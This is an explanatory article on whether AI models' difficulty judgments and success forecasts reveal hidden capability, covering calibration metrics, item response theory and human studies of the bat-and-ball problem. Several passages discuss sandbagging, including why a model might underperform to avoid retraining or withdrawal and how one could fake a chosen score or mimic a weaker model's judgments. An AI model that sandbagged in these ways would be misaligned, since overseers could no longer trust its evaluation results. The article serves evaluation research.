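# Can a model's difficulty judgments reveal its capability? Designing and testing evaluation items

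## What would it mean for a difficulty judgment to reveal capability?

A difficulty judgment is a statement, by a person or an AI model, of how hard a question or task is. Evaluators mostly infer what a model can do from how many test items (questions or tasks) it gets right. Difficulty judgments are a possible second source of evidence. An examiner who knows a subject well may be able to predict which questions students will get wrong, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might similarly reveal something about its own knowledge when it judges difficulty. No study seems to have tested the whole idea directly, so the case for it has to come from related research on exams, human self-assessment and how well models predict their own success.

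In a hypothetical test item, six people sit at a round table, and two of them refuse to sit side by side. The task is to count the possible seating arrangements, treating rotations of the table as the same arrangement. The correct answer is 72. Two models both answer 480, which would be right for six people on a bench. The evaluator then asks each model what share of secondary-school students would get the item right. Model A's estimate is 85%. Model B's estimate is 30%, with the explanation that most students will forget that rotations count only once. The actual share in this example is 32%.

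Both models scored zero, but model B's difficulty estimate is nearly exact, and B named the mistake that its own answer contains. B may have learned from text why students fail at such problems without being able to solve them itself. It may also have slipped, or worked out 72 and given 480 anyway. The evaluator can't tell which from the judgment, but it is a reason to look at B again, which the score alone didn't provide.

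### Why a low score is ambiguous

Capability means what a model can do when it is not holding back, which may differ from its test score. A low score reflects capability when the model fails because it lacks the ability, but a badly set up test can also lower the score, and tests are easy to set up badly. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 100 tasks that an agent must complete by typing commands into a computer terminal. The model scored 43% with one harness (the software that passes its commands to the machine and returns the output) and 25% with another. Evaluators use the term elicitation for finding the prompts, tools and settings that draw out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation describes only a testing configuration.

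The other reason a score may not match capability is sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any model that conceals its true capabilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds that the suppression must be strategic and depend on context, which excludes ordinary failures and refusals on safety grounds. A model could have a motive to sandbag because, as *Evaluation Awareness* from the policy think tank IAPS points out, showing dangerous skill in a test may lead to extra scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use.

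How these scores are interpreted matters because developers act on them. As Taylor and colleagues note, safety plans widely use tests of dangerous capabilities as triggers, so that a developer must add a particular safeguard if the model can do a particular thing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's strongest models, describes a biology test where the way refusals are counted determines whether the model crosses the warning threshold. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, and the threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63% but refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score became 90%.

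That correction works because a refusal is visible, whereas a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. OpenAI concluded from its own adversarial tests that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. In the system card for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic reported that monitoring had found no instances of models sandbagging unprompted. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI requires developers that sign it to use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model.

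### What a model can judge, and what "difficult" can mean

"How hard is this?" covers at least three requests, and each has its own answer key.

| Judgment | What the evaluator asks | What the answer is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for others | What share of students would get this right? | The students' results |
| Success forecast | How likely are you to get this right? | The model's own results on the item |
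| Effort forecast | How much time, or how many tokens, will you need? | The time or tokens the attempt used |

(A token is the chunk of text, often a word or part of one, in which models read and write.)

The last column matters most when the model may be dishonest. The model's own behavior determines whether its success and effort forecasts are correct, so it can predict failure, fail on purpose, and appear to know its limits. It cannot do the same with forecasts of how hard students found an item, because it cannot change their past results. This difference follows from the definitions alone, and no experiment has yet measured how much protection it gives.

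The way a difficulty judgment is requested changes what it means. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's role as observer from its role as actor. The observer sees each question with its correct solution and estimates how hard students will find it, while the actor answers the question without the solution. Seeing the solution keeps the observer from basing its estimate on a wrong answer of its own. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asks models to forecast their success before any attempt. On short coding tasks, it therefore turns off the hidden reasoning that some models do before replying, since a model could use that reasoning to solve the task first and then report the result instead of forecasting it.

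Effort can also be measured more loosely, as a self-rating. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on effort, ability, confidence and four other scales. Ratings of effort and ability often separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, so the scales don't all measure the same thing. But an effort rating of 7 doesn't predict a number of tokens, so it can't be checked against the model's log.

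"Difficult" also has three meanings here, since an item can be hard for people, for a population of models, or for one particular model. Test designers establish difficulty for people by giving the item to many of them. Each medical-licensing question that Li and colleagues used had been field-tested with over 300 students. To measure difficulty for a population of models, the same researchers treated their 20-odd models as examinees and estimated each item's difficulty from which models answered it correctly, using item response theory, a family of statistical models for test data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty for one model as its success rate over repeated attempts at the same question, usually 50. That rate depends on what counts as success. In the terminal tests of Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of tasks on an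 average single attempt, but 85% at least once in 32 attempts.

To compare two notions of difficulty, researchers rank the same items by each and compute a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. It is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks.

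If four items rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in difficulty for students and a model ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, two items are each one place out, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The measure depends only on how a model ranks items by difficulty, so a model that rates every item 20 points too easy loses no score. This is one reason Li and colleagues chose it.

By this measure, the three notions of difficulty differ considerably. The models' estimates of student difficulty had an average correlation of only 0.28 with actual student difficulty, and the difficulty calculated from the models' own right and wrong answers matched it even less well. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead used probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on a model's internal activations. On competition mathematics problems, probes predicted how hard students had found a problem with a correlation of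 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. So the models' activations represent what people find hard more accurately than what the models themselves can do. Difficulty for the model and difficulty for students also diverged with more reasoning. As the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation between the probe's estimate of difficulty for the model and difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

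This applies to model B and its round table. An accurate estimate of how students will do may come from memorized information about what students find hard, without any skill at the task. To treat such estimates as evidence of skill, an evaluator has to show that accuracy and skill are correlated on the items in question.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasts of success need different measures because each attempt either succeeds or fails. The most common is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every success had a higher forecast than every failure.

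A model forecasts a 90% and a 70% chance of success on two tasks it solves, and 80% and 40% on two it fails. Pairing each solved task with each failed one gives four pairs. The solved task has the higher forecast in three of them (the exception is 70% against 80%), so the AUROC is 0.75.

Calibration asks whether the percentages mean what they say.

If a model forecasts an 80% chance of solving each of ten tasks and solves eight, it is well calibrated at that level. If it solves only five, its 80% forecasts correspond to a 50% success rate.

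Overconfidence is cruder: the average forecast minus the actual success rate.

The four forecasts in the AUROC example average 70%, but the model solved half of the tasks, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A model can have zero overconfidence on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose it forecasts 100% on half its tasks and 0% on the rest, and solves half the tasks in each group. Its average forecast equals its success rate, but its forecasts don't help predict which tasks it will solve. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better.

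A model can be badly calibrated and still rank tasks well. Suppose it forecasts its chances of solving four tasks as 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, then solves the first two and fails the others. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is overconfident by 47.5 percentage points. Real models show a less extreme version of this pattern. Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks, and warned them in the prompt that a wrong "yes" would lead to a very serious mistake. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still ranked the tasks they could solve above the ones they couldn't more often than chance would explain.

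One of the two faults can also get worse while the other improves. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted whether learners would get the steps of a problem right. Its predictions were 33 percentage points too high on average, and their correlation with the outcomes was almost zero, at 0.03. With more context, the overestimate rose to 47 points, while the correlation improved slightly to 0.10. An evaluator with enough past data can subtract a steady bias, but that correction doesn't help when forecasts fail to distinguish one task from another.

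### Two uses for the same judgment

An evaluator might treat accurate difficulty judgments as a sign of ability. The evaluator would collect judgments from many models of known ability, keep the items that able and weak models judge differently, and estimate a new model's ability from its judgments of those items. Suvarna and colleagues report one task that would suit this procedure, mlflow-register. Qwen3.5-9B put its chance of success at 18% and solved the task once in 32 attempts, while the much larger GLM-5.2 put its chance at 96% and solved it 29 times. Another of their tasks, token-auth-websocket, would be useless here because both models forecast 88%, even though GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Whether judgments can measure ability depends on how many items resemble mlflow-register and whether anyone can identify them in advance.

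The other use is to treat a mismatch between judgments and scores as a sign of hidden ability. The model might judge difficulty better than its scores suggest it should, as model B did, or forecast far more successes than it achieves. But ordinary overconfidence can also produce the second kind of mismatch. On token-auth-websocket, Qwen3.5-9B forecast a high chance of success and never succeeded, as a model hiding its ability might, but there is no reason to think it was hiding anything. Across the 100 tasks of the easier benchmark, average forecasts exceeded results by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B, another small model, and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. A 30-point gap would therefore be unusual for GLM-5.2 but not for Qwen3.5-9B. The raw gap means little until the evaluator knows what gap to expect from an honest model of the same sort, and three models provide little evidence for that.

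Showing that difficulty judgments measure ability would not show that they can detect concealment. Judgments might track ability closely across a hundred honest models and still mislead about one with a reason to look weak, because that model can judge items the way a weak model would. Its scores and judgments would then agree, and a mismatch would appear only if it disguised its answers more carefully than its judgments. The worry has some support, since Taylor and colleagues found that models trained to imitate a weaker one escaped detection by testers who could see only their outputs.

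Poor self-knowledge makes it harder for a model to fake a chosen score, as Barkan and colleagues point out, because the model has to know which items it would otherwise get right. Suppose it can solve 60 items out of 100, believes it can solve 90, including those 60, and wants to score 50. It picks 50 of the 90 to answer honestly and deliberately gets the rest wrong. Only two thirds of its honest answers are right, so it scores about 33. An evaluator who knew roughly what to expect, say from the model's predecessor, might notice a result that low. Barkan and colleagues think current models would undershoot by enough to be caught, but they also warn that calibration could improve quickly, and a well-calibrated model would score the 50 it intended.

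## How does item response theory measure whether an item separates test-takers?

A large model nearly always solved the terminal task mlflow-register, and a small one almost never did. The task looks useful for evaluation, but results from two models can't show whether it would separate others as well. Item response theory (IRT) uses the answers of many test-takers to estimate how sharply each item separates able from weak ones. IRT deals with right and wrong answers, but any measure of judgment discrimination, meaning how much judgments of an item change with the judge's ability, would have to borrow ideas from it.

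### The two-parameter model

Much of the work on language models uses the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) credits to Lord (1952) and Birnbaum (1968). The model gives the probability *P* that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The test-taker's ability is written θ (theta), and the item's difficulty, *b*, is measured on the same scale. A test-taker whose ability equals *b* has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point.

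If two models with abilities of −1 and +1 attempt an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, their success rates are 0.12 and 0.88. On a second item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the rates are 0.38 and 0.62.

A right answer to the first item is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to come from the stronger model as from the weaker one, compared with only 1.6 times for the second item.

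The one-parameter, or Rasch, model assigns every item the same discrimination, so items differ only in difficulty. The three-parameter model lets discrimination vary and adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses, which matter on multiple-choice questions.

### How much one answer tells the evaluator

Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down the estimate of a test-taker's ability. In the 2PL, it is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when success and failure are equally likely, because a predictable answer adds little information. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 0.5 and the information is *a*²/4. This is 1 for the first item in the example and 0.0625 for the second, so one answer to the first gives as much information as sixteen answers to the second.

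The advantage disappears for test-takers far from the item's difficulty:

| Ability θ | Information when *a* = 2 | Information when *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.420 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.037 |

A model with an ability of 3 will almost certainly pass the sharper item, so the blunter item gives nearly four times as much information about it. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with an ability of 0, 25 items like the sharper one give a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for 25 items like the blunter one.

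The best items for one model may therefore be poor items for another. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard picked the more informative half of 250 school mathematics problems, first for models one unit below the middle of the ability scale and then for models one unit above it. On average, 23% of the items that appeared in either selection appeared in both, compared with about 33% for two random halves. Adaptive testing uses these differences by choosing each item based on the test-taker's previous answers.

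### Fitting the model to a table of answers

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, filled with ones for right answers and zeros for wrong ones. The evaluator knows neither the abilities nor the item parameters at the start, and needs each to estimate the other. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe one way out, which is to alternate:

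1. Guess each model's ability from its share of right answers.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and discrimination that best fit each item's column.
3. Hold the items fixed and find the ability that best fits each model's row.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

"Best fit" means the highest probability for the answers the models gave. The procedure minimizes −Σ[*Y* log *P* + (1 − *Y*) log(1 − *P*)] in the notation of *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over the whole table. A common alternative, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and averages over that curve while fitting the items, then estimates individual abilities.

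The table doesn't determine the units of the scale, because halving every ability and difficulty and doubling every discrimination leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. On mlflow-register, for example, the success rates of the two models (29/32 and 1/32) fix only the product of the task's discrimination and the gap between the models' abilities, at about 5.7. The discrimination would be 2.9 if the gap were 2, and 1.4 if the gap were 4. Evaluators therefore need a convention to set the units, usually that the abilities in some reference group have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

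An item that every model passes can't help rank the models, because they all get the same score on it. The fit also keeps improving as the item's estimated difficulty falls towards minus infinity. Items that every model fails can't help rank them either, their estimated difficulty rises towards infinity, and some are broken. In *MMGist* (2026), a study of benchmarks that combine images and text, 12 models all failed 695 of 23,250 items, and a manual check found defects in 27.8% of those.

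Perfect separation also makes an item's discrimination hard to estimate. Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two weaker ones fail an item that the two stronger ones pass. If the item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the probability of this result is 0.48. With a discrimination of 10 it is 0.99, and larger values bring it even closer to 1. The estimated discrimination therefore grows without limit, even though four answers are weak evidence that the item separates models so sharply. An ordinary item is also more likely to split the models cleanly by chance when there are fewer of them.

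### How stable discrimination is for language models

An evaluator who picks the items that seem most discriminating may mostly pick items that look that way by chance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how serious this problem is. They gave 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks to up to 192 chat models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that only look harmful, and give truthful answers. The safe response counts as correct, so "ability" here means a tendency to behave as the benchmark rewards. The researchers dropped unanswered prompts and those on which all models scored the same, then fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark using the remaining 5,067 prompts.

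To test the estimates, they divided the models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked those items' discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on average over ten splits. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, they kept 38%.

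Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regularized the estimates by adding prior distributions that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones unless the data strongly support them. This greatly increased the share of estimated discrimination kept, to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. An evaluator who took the estimates for the best AdvBench items at face value would still overstate their discrimination by nearly half.

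Testing more models would also make the item parameters more accurate, but slowly. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in those parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Adding items improves the estimates of model abilities but does little for the item parameters, according to *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026). Unlike human exams, which often have thousands of test-takers, AI evaluations tend to have many items and few models. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

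Difficulty estimates look much steadier. *RIDE* (2025) added two weaker models to the 35 that had answered 2,000 mathematics items, and the difficulty ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 1.00 to two decimals. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports average correlations of at least 0.97 when one of 12 models is left out. Nearly all the data stay the same from one fit to the next in these tests, so they are milder than the test in the safety study, which compared two halves with no models in common.

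The safety data provide mixed evidence on whether discrimination is so hard to estimate that an evaluator should ignore it and use the Rasch model. Fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all of them. But the Rasch model scored better on seven under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

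How much an item's discrimination matters depends on what the evaluator wants to do. Bulut analysed 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. On the 473 tasks that some but not all runs solved, the 2PL model, which lets discrimination vary between items, fitted better than the Rasch model, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. So discrimination hardly matters for ranking agents that have taken the whole test. It matters when an evaluator has to choose a few items out of many, which is also when errors in the estimates matter most.

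### The same items in another language

Discrimination does not appear to be a fixed property of a question, since estimates of it change substantially under translation. Dhar and colleagues gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a set of general-knowledge questions in seven languages. They fitted a separate item response model for each language. The average rank correlation between languages was just under 0.5 for difficulty estimates and about 0.10 for discrimination estimates.

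Most of the items that best separated models in one language were not the ones that best separated them in another. The small number of models can't fully explain this. When the researchers split the models in half within one language, the two halves' discrimination estimates for the mathematics problems correlated at 0.61, even though each half had only 51 models. Differences in scale can't explain it either, since a change of units multiplies every discrimination by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

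Dhar and colleagues conclude that discrimination reflects how an item is worded in each language. That is plausible, but they didn't test wording directly, and all their models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Their discrimination estimates also depended heavily on the fitting method. When they fitted the 2PL to the same answers by two methods, the estimates correlated at only 0.13. They rejected one method because its prior assumptions overwhelmed the data.

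For the general-knowledge questions, using discrimination made item selection worse. Dhar and colleagues chose half the questions and checked how well scores on them reproduced the full ranking of models not used in the fitting. Choosing by the 2PL's difficulty estimates alone gave a typical correlation of 0.93. Adding discrimination lowered it to 0.83, still better than the about 0.70 from random questions. On the mathematics problems, the choice made little difference.

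High discrimination doesn't guarantee a good question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found that items with writing flaws or shortcuts to the answer had higher discrimination. If only stronger models can spot a shortcut, the question will separate models well, but not by the skill the evaluator meant to test.

### One scale may not order all models on all items

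The 2PL describes each model with a single number, its ability. Two models with the same ability must therefore have the same chance of success on every item. Because discrimination is positive, a model with higher ability must have a higher chance of success on every item.

*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A version of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 3,253 items correctly, and a much larger model from DeepSeek answered 3,239 correctly. Their totals differ by 14, but exactly one of the two models was right on 2,158 items.

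Two equally able models would also disagree on many items by chance, so the count is weak evidence by itself. The results by task are stronger evidence, because no single ability scale can produce both of these gaps: on 250 questions about the order of adjectives, Phi scored 92% and DeepSeek 56%, while on 250 questions about geometric shapes, Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%.

The latent space item response model (LSIRM) allows for such differences by placing models and items on a shared map. It starts from the Rasch model and lowers a model's chance of success on an item the further apart the two lie:

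log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = θ + β − *d*

Here β is the item's easiness, and *d* is the distance on the map. Two models with the same θ can do well on different items because they are at different points on the map.

Luo and colleagues found that items in the same task often clustered on the map by their correct answer. In a logic task called Web of Lies, one model got all 122 items right whose answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong whose answer was "No". Another did the reverse. Both would score about 50%, but neither score is good evidence of how well the model reasons logically. How well an item from this task seemed to discriminate would depend on how many models of each kind were in the sample.

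The researchers then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular correct answers. When they removed that contribution, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th, though the median change was only 61 places. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In a separate test with 17 models, a similar adjustment made the ranking agree less with one based on scoring the full text of the answers. Response habits also didn't explain everything, because the map still improved predictions of unseen answers after the researchers accounted for the task and the correct answer.

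The safety benchmarks show a starker conflict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Models that scored higher on a single refusal scale would therefore fail more of the items that reward answering harmless requests. An evaluator can reduce the problem by fitting each narrow subject separately, as Takayama and Shimizu did. However, the Web of Lies results show that models can have opposite habits even within a single task.

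### Why discrimination has to be estimated again

Even on a one-dimensional test, an item's discrimination depends on who takes it, partly because of the units. If the reference group's standard deviation is set to 1, discrimination measures how sharply success rises per standard deviation of that group's ability. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 in a broad group of models, and the evaluator refits it on a group with half the spread. One standard deviation now covers half as much ability, so the item's discrimination falls to 1. The median of 2.3 that Bulut found for SWE-bench Verified comes from runs submitted over three years, with success rates from 0.4% to 79%. The same tasks would probably have lower discrimination among this year's best agents alone.

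Guessing has a larger effect. Suppose a four-option question has a difficulty of 3, a discrimination of 2 and a guessing floor of 25%. Models with abilities of −1 and +1 get it right 25% and 26% of the time, so a 2PL fitted to models like these would estimate its discrimination as close to zero. Models with abilities of 2 and 4 get it right 34% and 91% of the time, so the question separates them very well.

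Something like this may explain the pattern that Takayama and Shimizu found in data from more than 6,500 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 academic subjects. Average discrimination ranged from 1.93 in high-school government and politics to 0.16 in high-school mathematics. (Their formula includes a constant of 1.702, so the equivalent values in the version used here are about 3.3 and 0.27.) In mathematics, the median difficulty was more than two standard deviations above the average model's ability, and 121 of the 270 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. These models had to pick an answer without working through the problem first. Current reasoning models would probably answer nearly all of the questions correctly, so the questions would be too easy to separate them.

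Many benchmarks have already reached that point. In *MMGist*, 49.7% of the items had an average accuracy above 90% across 12 current models. At a success rate of 90%, an item gives 36% of its maximum information, and at 99% it gives only 4%. Evaluators can place a new model on an existing scale without retesting older models by holding the item parameters fixed, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* does. But those parameters describe how the items behaved for the models that supplied the original answers. As models improve, evaluators have to refit the parameters on current models and replace items that no longer separate them.

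## Do capable people judge difficulty differently from weak ones?

Difficulty judgments can measure ability only if able and weak judges disagree about how hard the same item is. In the best-known item of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

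*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) included the bat-and-ball problem in a three-item test of whether people check the first answer that occurs to them. Respondents also estimated what share of other people would solve the problem. Those who answered 10 cents estimated 92% on average, and those who correctly answered 5 cents estimated 62%.

Both estimates were much too high. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites an analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of people solved the problem, and in one online sample, described in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 43.5% did. The solvers were closer to the truth but still off by about 19 to 30 points, so the signal is the 30-point gap between the groups' estimates, not the accuracy of either group. The evidence for that gap is thin. Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*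 that it comes from unpublished data that Frederick mentioned only briefly. Without the spread of the estimates, nobody can tell how much the two groups' estimates overlapped.

### Why solvers expect others to fail

Frederick thought that most solvers had considered 10 cents and rejected it, so they knew that not everyone would reject it. Some solvers had crossed out "10 cents" in the margin and written "5 cents" beside it, and nobody had done the reverse. People who stop at 10 cents see an easy subtraction and no reason for anyone to get it wrong. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013), in *The Metacognitive Advantage of Deliberative Thinkers*, found support for this explanation in seven studies.

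Mata and Almeida (2014), in *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking*, tested the explanation more directly. They gave 81 people two trap problems and two similar problems whose obvious answer was right. Depending on the trap problem, 52% to 78% of those who solved it said they had considered another answer first, compared with at most 25% of those who got it wrong. Participants also guessed how a stranger had answered, using a clue such as "John took quite some time to think". The 32 people who solved only one of the two trap problems followed the clue 75% of the time on the problem they had solved and 38% of the time on the one they had missed.

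Part of that difference is automatic, because people who don't know the right answer can't predict that someone else will give it. Mata and Almeida therefore asked a second group only whether the stranger had been right or wrong. Better solvers still used the clues more (correlation 0.41).

The comparison within the same 32 people suggests that the insight comes from solving a particular item more than from being a good reasoner in general. If so, a judgment about a trap item mainly shows whether the judge solved that item. An honest person's answer already shows this, so the judgment would be most useful with someone who had solved the item and was hiding it.

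Capable people may nonetheless be more confident of their own success. Sinayev and Peters cite an experiment by De Neys and colleagues in which people who solved the bat-and-ball problem were more confident in their answers than people who missed it. This is compatible with Frederick's finding, though Sinayev and Peters consider it inconsistent with his explanation. Someone who has noticed that the tempting answer is wrong has good reason to trust their own answer and to doubt other people's. An evaluator who averaged people's confidence in themselves and in others into one "difficulty" score could therefore hide the difference between capable and weak people.

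A stronger objection, from Sinayev and Peters, is that the bat-and-ball problem also tests arithmetic. In one experiment, 58% of people got the price of a bagel wrong when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel. That problem has the same structure as the bat and ball but no tempting wrong answer. A person could therefore notice a trap, judge the item hard and still fail it. This seems rare with the bat and ball, since only 3.3% of the answers in *Upon Repeated Reflection* were neither 5 nor 10 cents. It could be common on items that take more work after the trap is avoided.

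### The error survives reflection

Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reviews 59 more studies of the problem, which Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published in 2023. In a version with prices of $110 and $100, they asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Most still answered $10, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023). They told other participants that the answer was $5 and that they should enter 5, and 23% still got it wrong. Some may have been joking, since they had no money at stake. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome* adds that most people who answered $10 were completely sure they were right.

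In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer said that encouraging people to take extra time had little effect. Asking judges to think harder about an item's difficulty would probably not close the gap between solvers and non-solvers either.

The follow-up also reveals an ability that difficulty judgments would miss. Meyer and Frederick call some people "careless" because they answer $10 but correct themselves once they hear that $10 is wrong. These people's first answers understate what they can do. But because they hadn't noticed the trap, they would presumably have called the problem easy, like everyone else who missed it.

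### The curse of knowledge

On items without a trap, knowing the answer tends to raise people's estimates of how many others will know it, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, observed it developing over a single session. In their study, 131 students went through a set of 40 trivia questions three times. After each question, the students saw the correct answer and estimated what share of their peers would know it without studying. Tullis and Feder compared these estimates with the results of 100 earlier students.

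| | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judges answered correctly | 43% | 88% |
| Average estimate for other students | 53% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimates and actual difficulty | 0.55 | 0.49 |

As the students learned the answers, they overestimated their peers more and became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. At first, they could judge what others would find hard from their own failures and hesitations. By the third round they knew nearly all the answers, so their own experience no longer helped them tell the questions apart. Tullis and Feder found that students relied less on that experience as it became less informative, but the students had nothing better to use instead.

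This effect is too small to use as a measure of anyone's ability. The average estimate rose by four points while the judges' own scores doubled. Even in the first round, the judges' average estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points, so a single judge's average is very weak evidence of how much that judge knows.

The effect also depends on the procedure. When Tullis and Feder let students estimate difficulty without answering first, repetition no longer made the estimates worse. In an experiment that revealed the answers to only half of the questions, students ranked those questions by difficulty more accurately than the rest, though they overestimated their peers more. Seeing an answer can help people judge difficulty, for example when the answer is obscure. This supports showing judges the solution, as Li and colleagues did with their models, if the evaluator needs to know which questions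 are harder and not how hard they are.

Experts also misjudge how long beginners need to learn a task. In the late 1990s Pamela Hinds asked people to estimate this for simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. According to the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time.

Exam boards could have the same problem when they set pass marks. In the widely used Angoff method, a panel of experts estimates what share of barely competent candidates would answer each item correctly, and the estimates add up to the pass mark. If panel members give higher estimates for items they know well, the pass mark depends partly on what the panel knows. An evaluator would need this effect to measure the judges' own ability from their estimates.

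### Finding experts from what they predict about others

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use predictions about other people to find the right answer when most of a crowd is wrong. One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect others to disagree with them. The method has four steps:

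1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person what share of the group will give each answer.
3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose the answer that received more votes than the group predicted.

To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People know both figures but not which one applies, and they start out thinking the two cases are equally likely. Each person treats their own opinion as evidence. Those who lean towards yes put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, so they predict 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% yes votes. Those who lean towards no put the chance at 20% and predict 66%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual share is 60%. Both groups predict more yes votes than there are, so "no" is more popular than predicted.

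Frederick's averages have the same pattern. People who answered 10 cents expected 92% to agree with them, which left at most 8% for "5 cents". People who solved the problem expected 62% to say 5 cents. In a group where 32% solve it, the average prediction for "5 cents" would be at most 0.68 × 8 + 0.32 × 62, or about 25%. The actual share, 32%, is higher, so the method would choose the right answer even though two thirds of the group got it wrong. With these estimates, it would do so whenever more than about 17% of the group solved it.

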